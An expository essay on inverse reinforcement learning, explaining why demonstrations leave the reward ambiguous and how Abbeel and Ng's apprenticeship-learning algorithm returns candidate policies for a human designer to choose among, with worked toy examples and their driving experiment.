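# Human selection among candidate reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning

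## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why the answer is not unique

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, such as a person driving or a pilot flying a helicopter. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, with higher numbers for better situations. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it.

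Russell also saw the main difficulty in 1998. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch restate it, even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Many reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, so something else has to decide among them. In the best-known early algorithm, which Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person can make this choice. The algorithm returns a set of policies, each derived from a different reward, and the agent's designer tries them out and keeps one that performs acceptably.

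### States, policies and the value of a policy

Nearly all of this work models an agent in a world as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after a given action in a given state, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. Reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

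The rest of this section uses a toy example. A cart starts at a junction. One road leads to a depot, where the cart then stays forever. The other leads to a yard, where the cart can stay or drive back to the junction. Each move takes one step, nothing is random, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Three policies produce different behaviour from the junction: drive to the depot, drive to the yard and stay, or shuttle between the yard and the junction forever.

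A realistic problem has too many states to give each its own reward, so Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is linear in a short list of features, which are measured properties of a state. In their driving example, one feature records whether the car has just collided with another, and a second records whether it is in the middle lane. Each feature has a weight that sets how much it counts. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s and w is the list of weights, the reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), which is each feature times its weight, added up. They write w* for the weights of the true reward, which expresses what is wanted and which the algorithm never sees.

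The linear form has a consequence on which everything later depends. The weights are fixed numbers, so they come out of both the sum over time and the expectation:

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows policy π. It depends on the policy and the world but not on the reward. The policy's value under any weights is the dot product of those weights and μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations have equal value under every choice of weights.

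For the cart, let the features simply mark which of the three states it is in. The feature expectations are then the discounted time it spends in each place:

| Policy | Junction | Depot | Yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the depot | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Drive to the yard and stay | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Shuttle between yard and junction | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

If the depot is worth 1 per step and the other places nothing, the three policies have values 9, 0 and 0.

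### Why work backwards at all

Abbeel and Ng's motive was practical. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". In a footnote they concede that the true reward may be easy to name in English, for example as "personal happiness", but this doesn't help unless someone can express it as a function of the problem's states. Engineers instead adjusted the reward values by hand until the behaviour looked right. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, describe the same manual tuning in spoken dialogue systems, where someone has to balance the reward for a successful conversation against the penalties for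 a failed one and for asking another question.

Showing a machine what to do is easier than specifying it, but the machine needs to do more than copy what it is shown. Abbeel and Ng point out that traffic is different every time, so a car that blindly repeated the expert's path would fail. (The expert is whoever gives the demonstrations, who need not be the designer.) Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, will probably make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function carries over and can be used to compute a new policy.

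That is a good argument for wanting the expert's actual reward, but a much weaker one for wanting any reward that happens to fit the demonstrations. The method can check only whether a reward fits them.

### Where the ambiguity comes from

Suppose the expert, starting at the junction, drives the cart to the depot, and suppose that this is optimal for whatever the expert wants. Write J, D and Y for the rewards per step at the junction, the depot and the yard. Driving to the depot has to be at least as good as staying in the yard, and comparing the first two rows of the table gives D ≥ Y. It also has to be at least as good as shuttling, which works out to 1.9D ≥ Y + 0.9J. The demonstration supports nothing beyond these two inequalities. Here are some rewards that satisfy both, with the action each of them makes best if the cart ever finds itself in the yard:

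| Junction | Depot | Yard | Best action in the yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Return |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | Return |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Return |
| 0 | −1 | −2 | Return |
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | Stay |

These reward functions explain the expert's behaviour in very different ways. In one, the goal is to reach the depot. In another, the depot is worth nothing and the goal is to avoid the yard. In the fifth row, the depot is bad, but the cart goes there because the alternatives are worse.

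*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) sorts the causes of unidentifiability into three classes, a useful division because the classes differ in how much harm they do.

A constant reward, typically zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal. It therefore fits any demonstration, so further demonstrations cannot rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore require the algorithm to identify the expert's reward only when that reward is not constant.

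Another source of ambiguity is a change of units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, the third row of the table is the second row plus 5. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial, since the two rewards express the same incentives in different notation. They remove it by shifting and scaling every reward so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1. The second and third rows then become identical, but the fourth becomes (1, 1, 0) and the fifth (1, 0.5, 0), so those really are different rewards.

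The remaining ambiguity, which is the one that matters, is between rewards that differ in substance but are equally consistent with the observed behaviour. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, because more experiments can reduce it. If the cart starts in the yard and the expert drives out, the last row of the table is ruled out. The second and fourth rows both remain possible, and distinguishing them requires a different road map. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose the transition probabilities freely can identify the reward up to units with a small (logarithmic) number of environments, but Abbeel and Ng's designer has only one.

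When rewards can depend on moves between states, and not just on states, there is another way for different rewards to have the same optimal policies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ does not change which policies are optimal, where Φ can be any function of the states and is called a potential. They also showed that any other change, apart from positive rescaling, can produce a worse policy unless one assumes more about the environment. Engineers use this technique, called reward shaping, to give a learning agent hints along the way.

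It works because the additions cancel over time. If the yard has a potential of 10 and the other two places have 0, the cart gains a bonus of 9 for driving into the yard. If it stays, it loses 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of exactly 9. If it drives back out, it loses 10 one step later, which also discounts to 9. The additions sum to zero on every route, so the depot is as attractive as before. But a person reading this reward function would see a large bonus for entering the yard and could easily conclude that the cart should go there.

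Demonstrations also leave the reward uncertain in places the expert never goes. The cart's demonstration contains no decision made in the yard, so it sets only an upper limit on the yard's reward. The reward can't be high enough to have made a detour worthwhile, but it can be arbitrarily low. Most demonstrations of complicated tasks have the same limitation. For example, a competent driver stays out of the ditch, so a recording of competent driving limits how good the ditch can be but not how bad.

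### Ng and Russell's condition

The inequalities for the cart came from listing its policies, which nobody can do in a large problem. Ng and Russell found a test that needs only one comparison per state and action. A policy is optimal if and only if no single deviation pays: taking some other action once, and following the policy from then on, must never give a higher value. For rewards on states this becomes

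(Pᴱ − Pᵃ)(I − γPᴱ)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here R is the list of rewards, one per state. Pᴱ is the table of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and Pᵃ is the same table when the agent takes action a in every state. Under the expert's policy, the value of a state is its own reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ. The list of state values V therefore satisfies V = R + γPᴱV, and solving for V gives (I − γPᴱ)⁻¹R. Multiplying this by Pᴱ − Pᵃ gives the expected value of the next state under the expert's action minus its expected value under action a. This difference must be at least zero in every state.

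For a known environment and policy, the requirement that the policy be optimal is a set of linear inequalities in the reward R. The rewards that satisfy them form a region with flat sides. Amin and Singh point out that this region is a convex polytope if the size of the rewards is also capped. Linear programming can search the region efficiently, but choosing one reward over another within it requires a further criterion.

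### The feasible set

Later authors call this region the feasible set: all the reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Ng and Russell with the implicit description above and Metelli and colleagues, in 2021, with an explicit one, which amounts to a recipe for making feasible rewards. In the discounted setting it is

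r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a).

The values V, one per state, can be any numbers. The penalties A must be zero for the actions the expert takes and can be zero or more for the rest. Every such choice of V and A gives a reward for which the expert's policy is optimal, and every reward with that property can be written this way. The terms in V are potential shaping again, with the sign reversed, so a feasible reward consists of penalties for departing from the expert's actions plus arbitrary shaping that can obscure them.

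The set of rewards compatible with an expert's behaviour depends on what one assumes about the expert. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the set for an expert who acts optimally and for two kinds of expert who choose better actions more often but not always the best one. The three sets differ, but each contains many rewards and is unbounded.

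The other qualification concerns states the expert never visits. Ng and Russell's condition assumes that the expert's action is known in every state, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) observes that several later definitions kept this assumption, although real demonstrations do not provide that information. One could accept only rewards that fit whatever the expert might have done in the unvisited states, but *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) proves that such a reward must make every action equally good there. For the cart, if the depot is worth 1 and the junction 0, the yard reward would have to be exactly 0.9 so that staying and leaving tie, and nobody has a reason to believe that it is. The newer definitions constrain the reward only through the states the expert reaches, which reflects the evidence more accurately and leaves a larger set of compatible rewards.

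### Picking one anyway

Ng and Russell needed an algorithm that returned a single reward, but many rewards can pass the test, a problem they called degeneracy. They added two preferences to choose among these rewards, which Jordan Alexander (2018) explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The first is for rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, with a cap on the size of any reward so that the margin cannot grow without limit. The second is for small rewards, and it subtracts a penalty of λ times the sum of their absolute values, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward. The user chooses λ, which sets how much weight small rewards get relative to a wide margin.

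Both preferences are reasonable, because a reward that barely distinguishes the expert's behaviour from its opposite explains it poorly, and simple explanations have a good record. But neither preference is a fact about the expert, and the cart example shows how much they can change the inferred reward while the expert's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the observer also knows that the expert would drive out of the yard, and every reward is limited to between −1 and 1. The margins, added over the states, come to 2.8D − 2Y − 0.8J. If λ is below 0.8, the best reward is −1 for the junction, 1 for the depot and −1 for the yard, which is the plain "depot is the goal" reward in other units. Between 0.8 and 2, the junction's reward becomes 0 and the yard's stays at −1, so the yard is now somewhere to avoid. Between 2 and 2.8, the yard is neutral again. Above 2.8, every reward is zero.

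Ng and Russell call these preferences "natural heuristics" in their abstract, and Alexander reports that they allowed for others. Choi and Kim later replaced the margin over the next-best action with the sum of the margins over all the alternatives, because they found that the sum worked better and that the original could fail when several policies are optimal. These are sensible engineering reasons, but they are not evidence about which reward the expert holds.

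Amin and Singh describe much of the earlier work as a search for selection rules of this kind, each picking some point in the feasible region. More recent papers often characterise the whole set instead, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) places itself in that tradition. An agent still has to act on some reward function, so its builder must either write a preference into the method beforehand or look at what the method produces and choose.

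## How the algorithm builds a set of candidates, and what the set guarantees

Abbeel and Ng let a person make the choice, but they first relax what the algorithm has to achieve. It does not have to recover the true weights. A policy's value under any weights w is w · μ(π), so a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's will earn nearly as much as the expert, whatever the true weights are. Write μᴱ for the expert's feature expectations. If μ(π) lies within a distance ε of μᴱ, then

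|w · μ(π) − w · μᴱ| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μᴱ‖ ≤ ε

for every w of length at most 1, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Limiting the length of w only fixes the units of reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, still presents the method in these terms: matching the expert's feature expectations is enough, even when the recovered reward differs from the true one.

Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for a given reward, not a policy with given feature expectations. The algorithm therefore tries a series of rewards until the resulting policies, taken together, match the expert's feature expectations.

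### The loop

The algorithm needs a model of the environment without its reward, the list of features, and an estimate of μᴱ from the demonstrations. It starts from an arbitrary policy, computes that policy's feature expectations, and then repeats four steps.

1. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by as much as possible. The expert's lead over the best of those policies is the margin, t.
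2. If t is at most ε, stop and return all the policies found.
3. Otherwise, solve for the best policy under the reward w · φ(s).
4. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add the policy to the list, and go back to step 1.

Step 1 solves t = max over w of min over j of w · (μᴱ − μⱼ), where μⱼ belongs to the j-th policy on the list. This resembles Ng and Russell's preference for a wide margin, but the margin is now between the expert and the policies already found, rather than between the expert's action and the alternatives in each state. The limit on the length of w makes step 1 a quadratic program, the same one that a support vector machine solves to separate two groups of points by the widest possible gap, with the expert alone in one group.

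Each policy can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, where its feature expectations are the coordinates. To follow a mixture of policies, the agent picks one at random at the start, with fixed probabilities, and keeps to it for the whole run. A mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members', so the mixtures of the policies found so far fill the convex hull of their points. The margin t is the distance from the expert's point to this hull. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) derives this equivalence from the minimax theorem. The weights w point from the nearest mixture towards the expert. The algorithm therefore stops when some mixture of its policies comes within ε of the expert.

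Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the loop as a game between two players. One learns to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far, and the other learns a policy that the first player can't distinguish from the expert's. On this reading the weights are a classifier, the term the article uses in preference to "reward function". I think this is the better way to understand them.

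A candidate's weights reflect whatever distinguished the expert from the earlier policies, which can be far from what the expert wanted. The starting policy has no weights because no reward produced it.

In the cart example from the previous section, the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of starting policy. The expert drives to the depot. If the algorithm starts from staying in the yard, step 1 gives weights of 0 for the junction, 0.71 for the depot and −0.71 for the yard. If it starts from shuttling, the weights are −0.39, 0.82 and −0.43. Both sets make driving to the depot optimal, and the algorithm stops one step later. A designer would conclude from the second set that the junction is a bad place to be, even though the demonstration is the same.

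### A run by hand

A slightly larger example, with two features and three policies, produces a real choice. Policy A collects only the first feature, B only the second, and C neither, so their feature expectations are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0, 0). Mixtures of the three policies can attain any point in the triangle with these corners, and no others. The expert collects both features equally, with feature expectations (0.5, 0.5). The algorithm starts from C, with ε = 0.

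| Policies found so far | Weights | Margin | Best policy under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | A and B tie; take A |
| C, A | (0, 1) | 0.5 | B |
| C, A, B | None separate the expert | 0 | Stop |

With only C on the list, the expert's lead over C is 0.5w₁ + 0.5w₂, which is largest when the weights are equal. Once A is added, the expert's lead over A is 0.5w₂ − 0.5w₁. Raising w₁ increases the lead over C but reduces the lead over A, and the smaller of the two is greatest when w₁ is zero. Once B is added, the expert's lead over B is exactly the negative of its lead over A, so no weights can make both positive. The margin is zero, and the algorithm returns C, A and B.

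The designer therefore receives A with weights (0.71, 0.71), B with weights (0, 1), and C with no weights. The weights that produced B give the first feature no value, although it makes up half of what the expert collected. If the solver had broken the tie the other way, B would have weights (0.71, 0.71) and A would have (1, 0).

### The projection variant

Abbeel and Ng also give a projection version that needs no quadratic program. It keeps a running point, which is a mixture of the points of the policies found so far, and uses the difference between the expert's point and the running point as the next weights. After solving for the new policy, it moves the running point along the line toward the new policy's point, stopping at the place nearest the expert's point. They compared the two versions on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, with 64 features marking different regions. Over 30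 iterations, both approached the expert at similar speeds, though the projection version was slightly faster.

Zahavy and colleagues recognised the projection version as an instance of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for minimising a convex function. It therefore shares that method's tendency to zigzag when the solution lies on the boundary of the attainable region, which is where the expert's point lies if the expert is optimal for some reward. In the example above, the running point's distance from the expert falls from 0.71 to 0.5, 0.22 and then 0.19 as the algorithm adds A, then B, then A again, this time with weights in the ratio 2 to 1. The starting policy C still makes up a quarter of the mixture, although matching the expert requires none of it.

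Their remedy is the "away step", which reduces the weight on a policy that makes the mixture worse. After the algorithm has added A and B once each, C's share is 0.3. An ordinary step would reduce it to 0.25, while an away step would reduce it to 0.02. With away steps, the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Zahavy and colleagues found that away steps had a clear advantage in a small grid world and a driving simulator.

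### How many iterations and demonstrations it takes

The loop always ends. Each new policy is optimal under the current weights, so under those weights it does at least as well as the expert. In the picture, its point lies level with the expert's or beyond it, as seen from the nearest mixture. Mixing in some of the new policy must therefore bring the mixture closer to the expert. Abbeel and Ng show that, while the distance is still at least ε, each iteration multiplies it by at most √(k / (k + (1 − γ)²ε²)), where k is the number of features. The distance can't start above √k/(1 − γ), since each feature lies between 0 and 1. The number of iterations is therefore at most of the order of

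k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

Suppose k = 15, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. The reward per step is at most 1, so no policy can have a value above 10, and ε is a tenth of that. In the worst case, each iteration reduces the distance by about 0.03%, and the proof gives a bound of about 11,000 iterations, each of which solves a full reinforcement learning problem. The Frank-Wolfe analysis removes the logarithm and lowers the bound to about 6,000. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* presents a different algorithm whose iteration count grows only with the logarithm of k. Its constants are larger, so with 15 features it also needs about 11,000 iterations, but with thousands of features it would need far fewer than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. These are all worst-case counts, and Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations in their driving experiment.

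These counts assume that step 3 finds the best policy exactly. Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, analyse a version with approximate subroutines. Their bound has nearly the same form, but ε² − εᴿᴸ replaces ε² in the denominator, where εᴿᴸ is the error of the reinforcement learning step. The bound is meaningful only if that error is smaller than ε², so a target of ε = 0.1 requires a solver with error below 0.01.

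A solver that falls further short can lead the loop to the wrong weights. In Arbital's example, a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learning agent can't do. Collecting stars then distinguishes the human from every policy on the list, so the weights favour stars. An agent trained on those weights may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

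The algorithm also has to estimate μᴱ. It adds up the discounted features along each demonstration and averages over all m of them. Abbeel and Ng show that the result comes within ε of the expert's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

The proof allows half of ε for error in the estimate and half for the loop. The estimate is within ε/2 of the truth if the estimate for each feature is within ε/(2√k). Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to differ from its expected value, then gives the number of demonstrations. With the figures above and δ = 0.05, this is 3,000 × 6.4, or about 19,200 demonstrations. The formula does not include the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy, a point Kathy Ge includes in lecture slides on the paper.

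The factor k in front is probably avoidable. If the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, the error in a policy's value can't exceed the largest error in any single feature, so dividing by √k is unnecessary. Syed and Schapire prove a bound without this factor for their own algorithm, and they believe the same analysis applies to the projection version. With the same figures, their bound is about 11,500. In practice, Abbeel and Ng used far less driving than that, with a single two-minute demonstration of each style.

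### What the returned set guarantees

Suppose the loop has stopped. If there were weights under which every policy on the list fell short of the expert by more than ε, step 1 would have found them, and the margin would have been greater than ε. So there are no such weights. For every w of length at most 1, the list contains some policy i with

w · μᵢ ≥ w · μᴱ − ε.

The true weights w* are one such w, so at least one candidate does nearly as well as the expert by the standard that matters. Which candidate it is depends on w*, which the algorithm never sees. The values in the A, B and C example show how much this can matter:

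| True weights w* | Expert | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Every row contains a candidate that does at least as well as the expert, but no single candidate does so in every row. If the true reward weights are (0.8, 0.2), a designer who picks A from the algorithm's output gets 0.8, and one who picks B from the same output gets 0.2.

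A mixture's value, by contrast, is the average of its members' values, weighted by their shares (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008, *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*). A mixture of half A and half B earns exactly what the expert earns in every row, with no need to know w*. Abbeel and Ng offer mixing as the alternative for anyone who does not want to ask for human help. The set guarantee also follows from this averaging, because an average can't exceed its largest member. If the mixture comes within ε of the expert, some policy in it must too.

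In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, the algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three simpler methods of imitation. They measured the algorithm's performance by the value of the best policy in the returned set, and they found that policy using the true reward, which they had generated themselves. The experiments show that the set contains a good policy, but they do not show whether a designer without the true reward would have picked it.

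Recent theory suggests that returning several candidates has a statistical advantage, on the same condition. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a one-step problem in which a learner sees an expert's responses to various inputs, knows a finite list of possible rewards, and may return several responses. Its score is the reward of the best response it returns. Suppose there are two possible responses, only one is good, and the expert gives the good one 52 per cent of the time. A learner that must return a single response needs thousands of demonstrations to detect this slight bias, while one that may return two can return both and always get the full reward.

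More generally, when the expert may be suboptimal, Chakraborty and Ma prove that allowing two responses instead of one reduces the number of demonstrations required from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. This still holds if the learner has to do well for every reward on the list at once, which is close to the guarantee above. But the learner needs fewer demonstrations because it no longer has to work out which response is better. Someone still has to choose between the responses afterwards, and the analysis assumes that they always choose correctly.

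### At most k + 1 policies to inspect

Abbeel and Ng point out in a footnote that the designer never needs to examine more than k + 1 policies, because Carathéodory's theorem shows that any mixture of points in k dimensions is also a mixture of at most k + 1 of them.

To see why, suppose the mixture closest to the expert uses more than k + 1 policies, with positive shares λᵢ that add up to 1. Then there are numbers cᵢ, one per policy and not all zero, such that Σ cᵢμᵢ = 0 and Σ cᵢ = 0. They exist because these conditions give k equations for the features and one for the sum, all with zero on the right-hand side, and there are more unknowns than equations. If we replace each share λᵢ with λᵢ − s·cᵢ, the shares still add up to 1 and the mixture's feature expectations stay the same for any s. Because the cᵢ add up to zero without all being zero, some are positive, and the shares of those policies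 shrink as s grows. We increase s from zero until the first share reaches zero, then remove that policy. Repeating this leaves a mixture of at most k + 1 policies with the same feature expectations.

The mixture is still within ε of the expert, so by the averaging argument the smaller set has the same guarantee as the full one. With 15 features and 30 iterations, the designer examines at most 16 policies instead of 31. In the A, B and C example, the designer needs only A and B.

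The reduction keeps a candidate about as good as the expert, but it may remove the best one. In the last row of the table above, where both features are bad, only policy C beats the expert, and the reduction removes it.

### When the choice matters

The designer's choice between A and B makes little difference in some rows of the table and determines most of the outcome in others. Abbeel and Ng do not work out why, but the reason can be derived from their definitions in a few lines.

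Suppose that a mixture with shares λᵢ comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations, and that the expert is optimal under the true weights. Let dᵢ be candidate i's shortfall, meaning the expert's value minus the candidate's value, both under w*. Values average across a mixture, so

Σ λᵢdᵢ = w* · (μᴱ − Σ λᵢμᵢ) ≤ ε.

No policy can beat an optimal expert, so no dᵢ is negative. Each term λᵢdᵢ is then at most the whole sum, and therefore

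dᵢ ≤ ε/λᵢ.

If ε is zero, every candidate with a positive share earns exactly what the expert earns. The designer can pick any of them, for any reason, without losing anything in the training environment. In the third row of the table, for example, the expert is optimal, A and B each have a share of one half, and both earn 0.5.

The bound weakens as the share shrinks. With ε = 1 and 16 candidates of equal share, it allows a shortfall of 16, when the gap between the best and worst conceivable policies is only 20. The average shortfall, weighted by share, is still at most 1, so the candidates can't all fall that far short, but one can if the others match the expert. A leftover such as C, with a share of zero, has no bound. In the third row, C earns 0 while the expert earns 0.5.

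A designer can compute the shares without knowing the true weights, so they could see which candidates have this protection before watching any of them. If several mixtures fit the expert equally well, the designer can use each candidate's largest share across those mixtures.

A suboptimal expert breaks the argument at the step where no dᵢ is negative. In the first row of the table, A's shortfall is −0.3 and B's is 0.3. They cancel, so the mixture matches the expert perfectly, and B is still much worse than the expert. If the expert falls short of the best possible value by Δ, measuring each candidate against that best value instead gives

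dᵢ ≤ (Δ + ε)/λᵢ − Δ.

For B, with Δ = 0.3, ε = 0 and a share of one half, this comes to 0.3, which equals B's shortfall. Matching the expert's feature expectations more precisely would not help, since ε is already zero.

The same case also gives the best reason for letting a person choose, because a candidate picked from the set can outperform the expert. Under (0.8, 0.2), A does so by 0.3. Syed and Schapire object that the mixture performs about as the expert does, so a poor expert produces a poor apprentice. Arbital goes further and concludes that the framework will never outperform the expert, but that is true only of the mixture, and only apart from the margin ε. A designer can gain by choosing well only when the expert is not optimal, and a bad choice can then do as much harm as a good one does good.

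All of this assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. Abbeel and Ng show that small departures from this assumption cause a limited loss, proportional to the largest error in any state. A missing feature can do much more harm. In the forum post *Goal completion*, an expert pilots a rocket to a space station, accelerating gently because anything stronger makes the passengers uncomfortable. The learner has features for elapsed time and for being docked, but none for acceleration. Its candidate policies are to dock as fast as possible, three steps sooner than the expert, or never to dock.

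A mixture that docks fast with probability γ³ and otherwise never docks matches the expert's known feature expectations exactly, so ε is zero. With γ = 0.9, the shares are about 73 and 27 per cent, both large. But the first candidate jolts the passengers and the second never arrives, so a designer who watched both would have to reject both. The gentle approach is suboptimal under any weights on the known features that give docking a positive or negative value, because the reason for docking gently is not among those features.

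## What the designer is asked to judge, and what that takes for granted

Abbeel and Ng describe the human step in one sentence. Once the loop has stopped, the designer should test or examine the policies by hand and "pick one with acceptable performance". They do not specify a test, define "acceptable", or say what to do if none of the policies is acceptable.

The designer only has to find an "acceptable" candidate, so she can stop at the first one that meets her own standard, without ranking the candidates or looking for the best. Her choice of what to keep afterwards matters more. She can keep the policy, so that the agent goes on behaving as it did in the test, or she can keep the weights that produced the policy and use them as a reward function, for example to train a new policy for a different road.

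The theory supports keeping a policy, because some policy in the set does nearly as well as the expert and a designer can check a policy by running it. Abbeel and Ng write that the theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of weights, so it doesn't support keeping the weights. Running a policy is also a poor check on the weights, because many other weights would have produced the same behavior. Keeping the weights is still tempting, since the usual argument for learning a reward is that it transfers to new situations better than a policy does.

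### The driving experiment

Abbeel and Ng carried out the human step themselves, in a simulated highway. The car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. It has five actions: steer into one of three lanes, or drive alongside the road on the left or the right. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

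- Nice: avoid collisions above all, and otherwise prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off-road.
- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right lane nice: stay in the right lane, but go off-road to avoid hitting cars there.
- Right lane nasty: drive off-road on the right, but return to the road to hit cars in the right lane.
- Middle lane: stay in the middle lane and ignore the other cars, which means crashing into every car in that lane.

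The algorithm used 15 features. Five recorded the car's position (three lanes and two sides), and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, in car lengths from −7 to +2, where zero is a collision. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations and then selected a policy by inspection.

They report that the algorithm "qualitatively" reproduced the demonstrated style in every case. They could not give a score because no one had specified a true reward for any of the styles. Instead they list the feature expectations of the driver and of the selected policy, which are mostly close. In the nice style, both spent 60 per cent of the time in the right lane. The match is worst for the nasty style, where the driver divided the time almost equally between the middle and right lanes, while the policy spent 32 per cent in the middle and 58 per cent on the right. The policy also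 spent slightly more time in collisions than the driver, 13 per cent against 12.

The experiment shows that people can find a good imitation in the returned set under nearly the easiest possible conditions. The people choosing had defined the styles, one of them had driven the demonstrations, and nobody else repeated the selection. They do not report how many candidates they examined or how many would have been good enough. Most may have driven acceptably, in which case the selection took no skill.

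### The weights behind the selected policies

Abbeel and Ng also print some of the weights that produced each selected policy:

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
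| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

They comment that the values generally make intuitive sense, and at a glance they do. Collisions have negative weights in both nice styles and positive weights in both nasty ones. The nice driver's favourite lane has the highest weight.

The nice style prefers the middle lane to the left lane, but their weights are almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The gap between the right and middle lanes is more than a hundred times as large. The selected policy still spent 23 per cent of its time in the middle lane and only 9 per cent in the left, probably because of the road's layout. A car that favours the right lane and has to overtake reaches the middle lane first. A designer watching this car would naturally conclude that the algorithm had learned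 the preference for the middle lane, although the weights barely reflect it.

The weights for the middle-lane style are stranger. Its driver ignores other cars, but collisions have a small positive weight, as though hitting a car were mildly desirable. The right lane has a weight of −0.51 and the left lane −0.28, while the verges on both sides have weights close to zero. If the middle lane closed, the position weights would therefore favor driving on the verge over using either of the other lanes, which nothing in the description of the style suggests.

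These oddities follow from how the algorithm works. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the five position features add up to 1. Adding the same number to all five weights therefore changes the value of every policy equally, and only the differences between position weights affect how policies compare. In every row of the table, the five position weights add up to zero, apart from rounding. Weights that point from a mixture of the earlier policies towards the expert driver would be expected to do this, because each position weight is proportional to the driver's share of time in that position minus the mixture's share.

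The middle-lane driver never left the middle lane, so the other four weights reflect only where the earlier policies drove. Those policies were often in the right lane, less often in the left, and hardly ever off the road. The collision weight is positive because the driver spent 6 per cent of the time in collisions and the earlier policies, on average, spent a little less.

The table also omits nine of the 15 weights, all for distances other than zero. If exactly one distance feature is active at a time, as the description suggests, then here too only the differences between their weights matter. A collision weight of +0.0094 would act as a penalty if the weights for keeping a distance were, say, 0.02. The right-lane nasty style suggests that the missing weights matter. Its weight for the right lane is slightly higher than its weight for driving off-road on the right, but the selected policy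 spent 73 per cent of its time off the road. Anyone judging a reward by reading it would need to see all 15 weights and know which features depend on each other.

### What the instruction assumes

The approach depends on a designer who can recognise good behaviour even though she cannot specify it. For example, most drivers can tell within a minute whether someone is driving recklessly, but few could write down the weights of a reward function for good driving. Engineers who adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right already rely on this ability, so they need no new skill to inspect the candidates.

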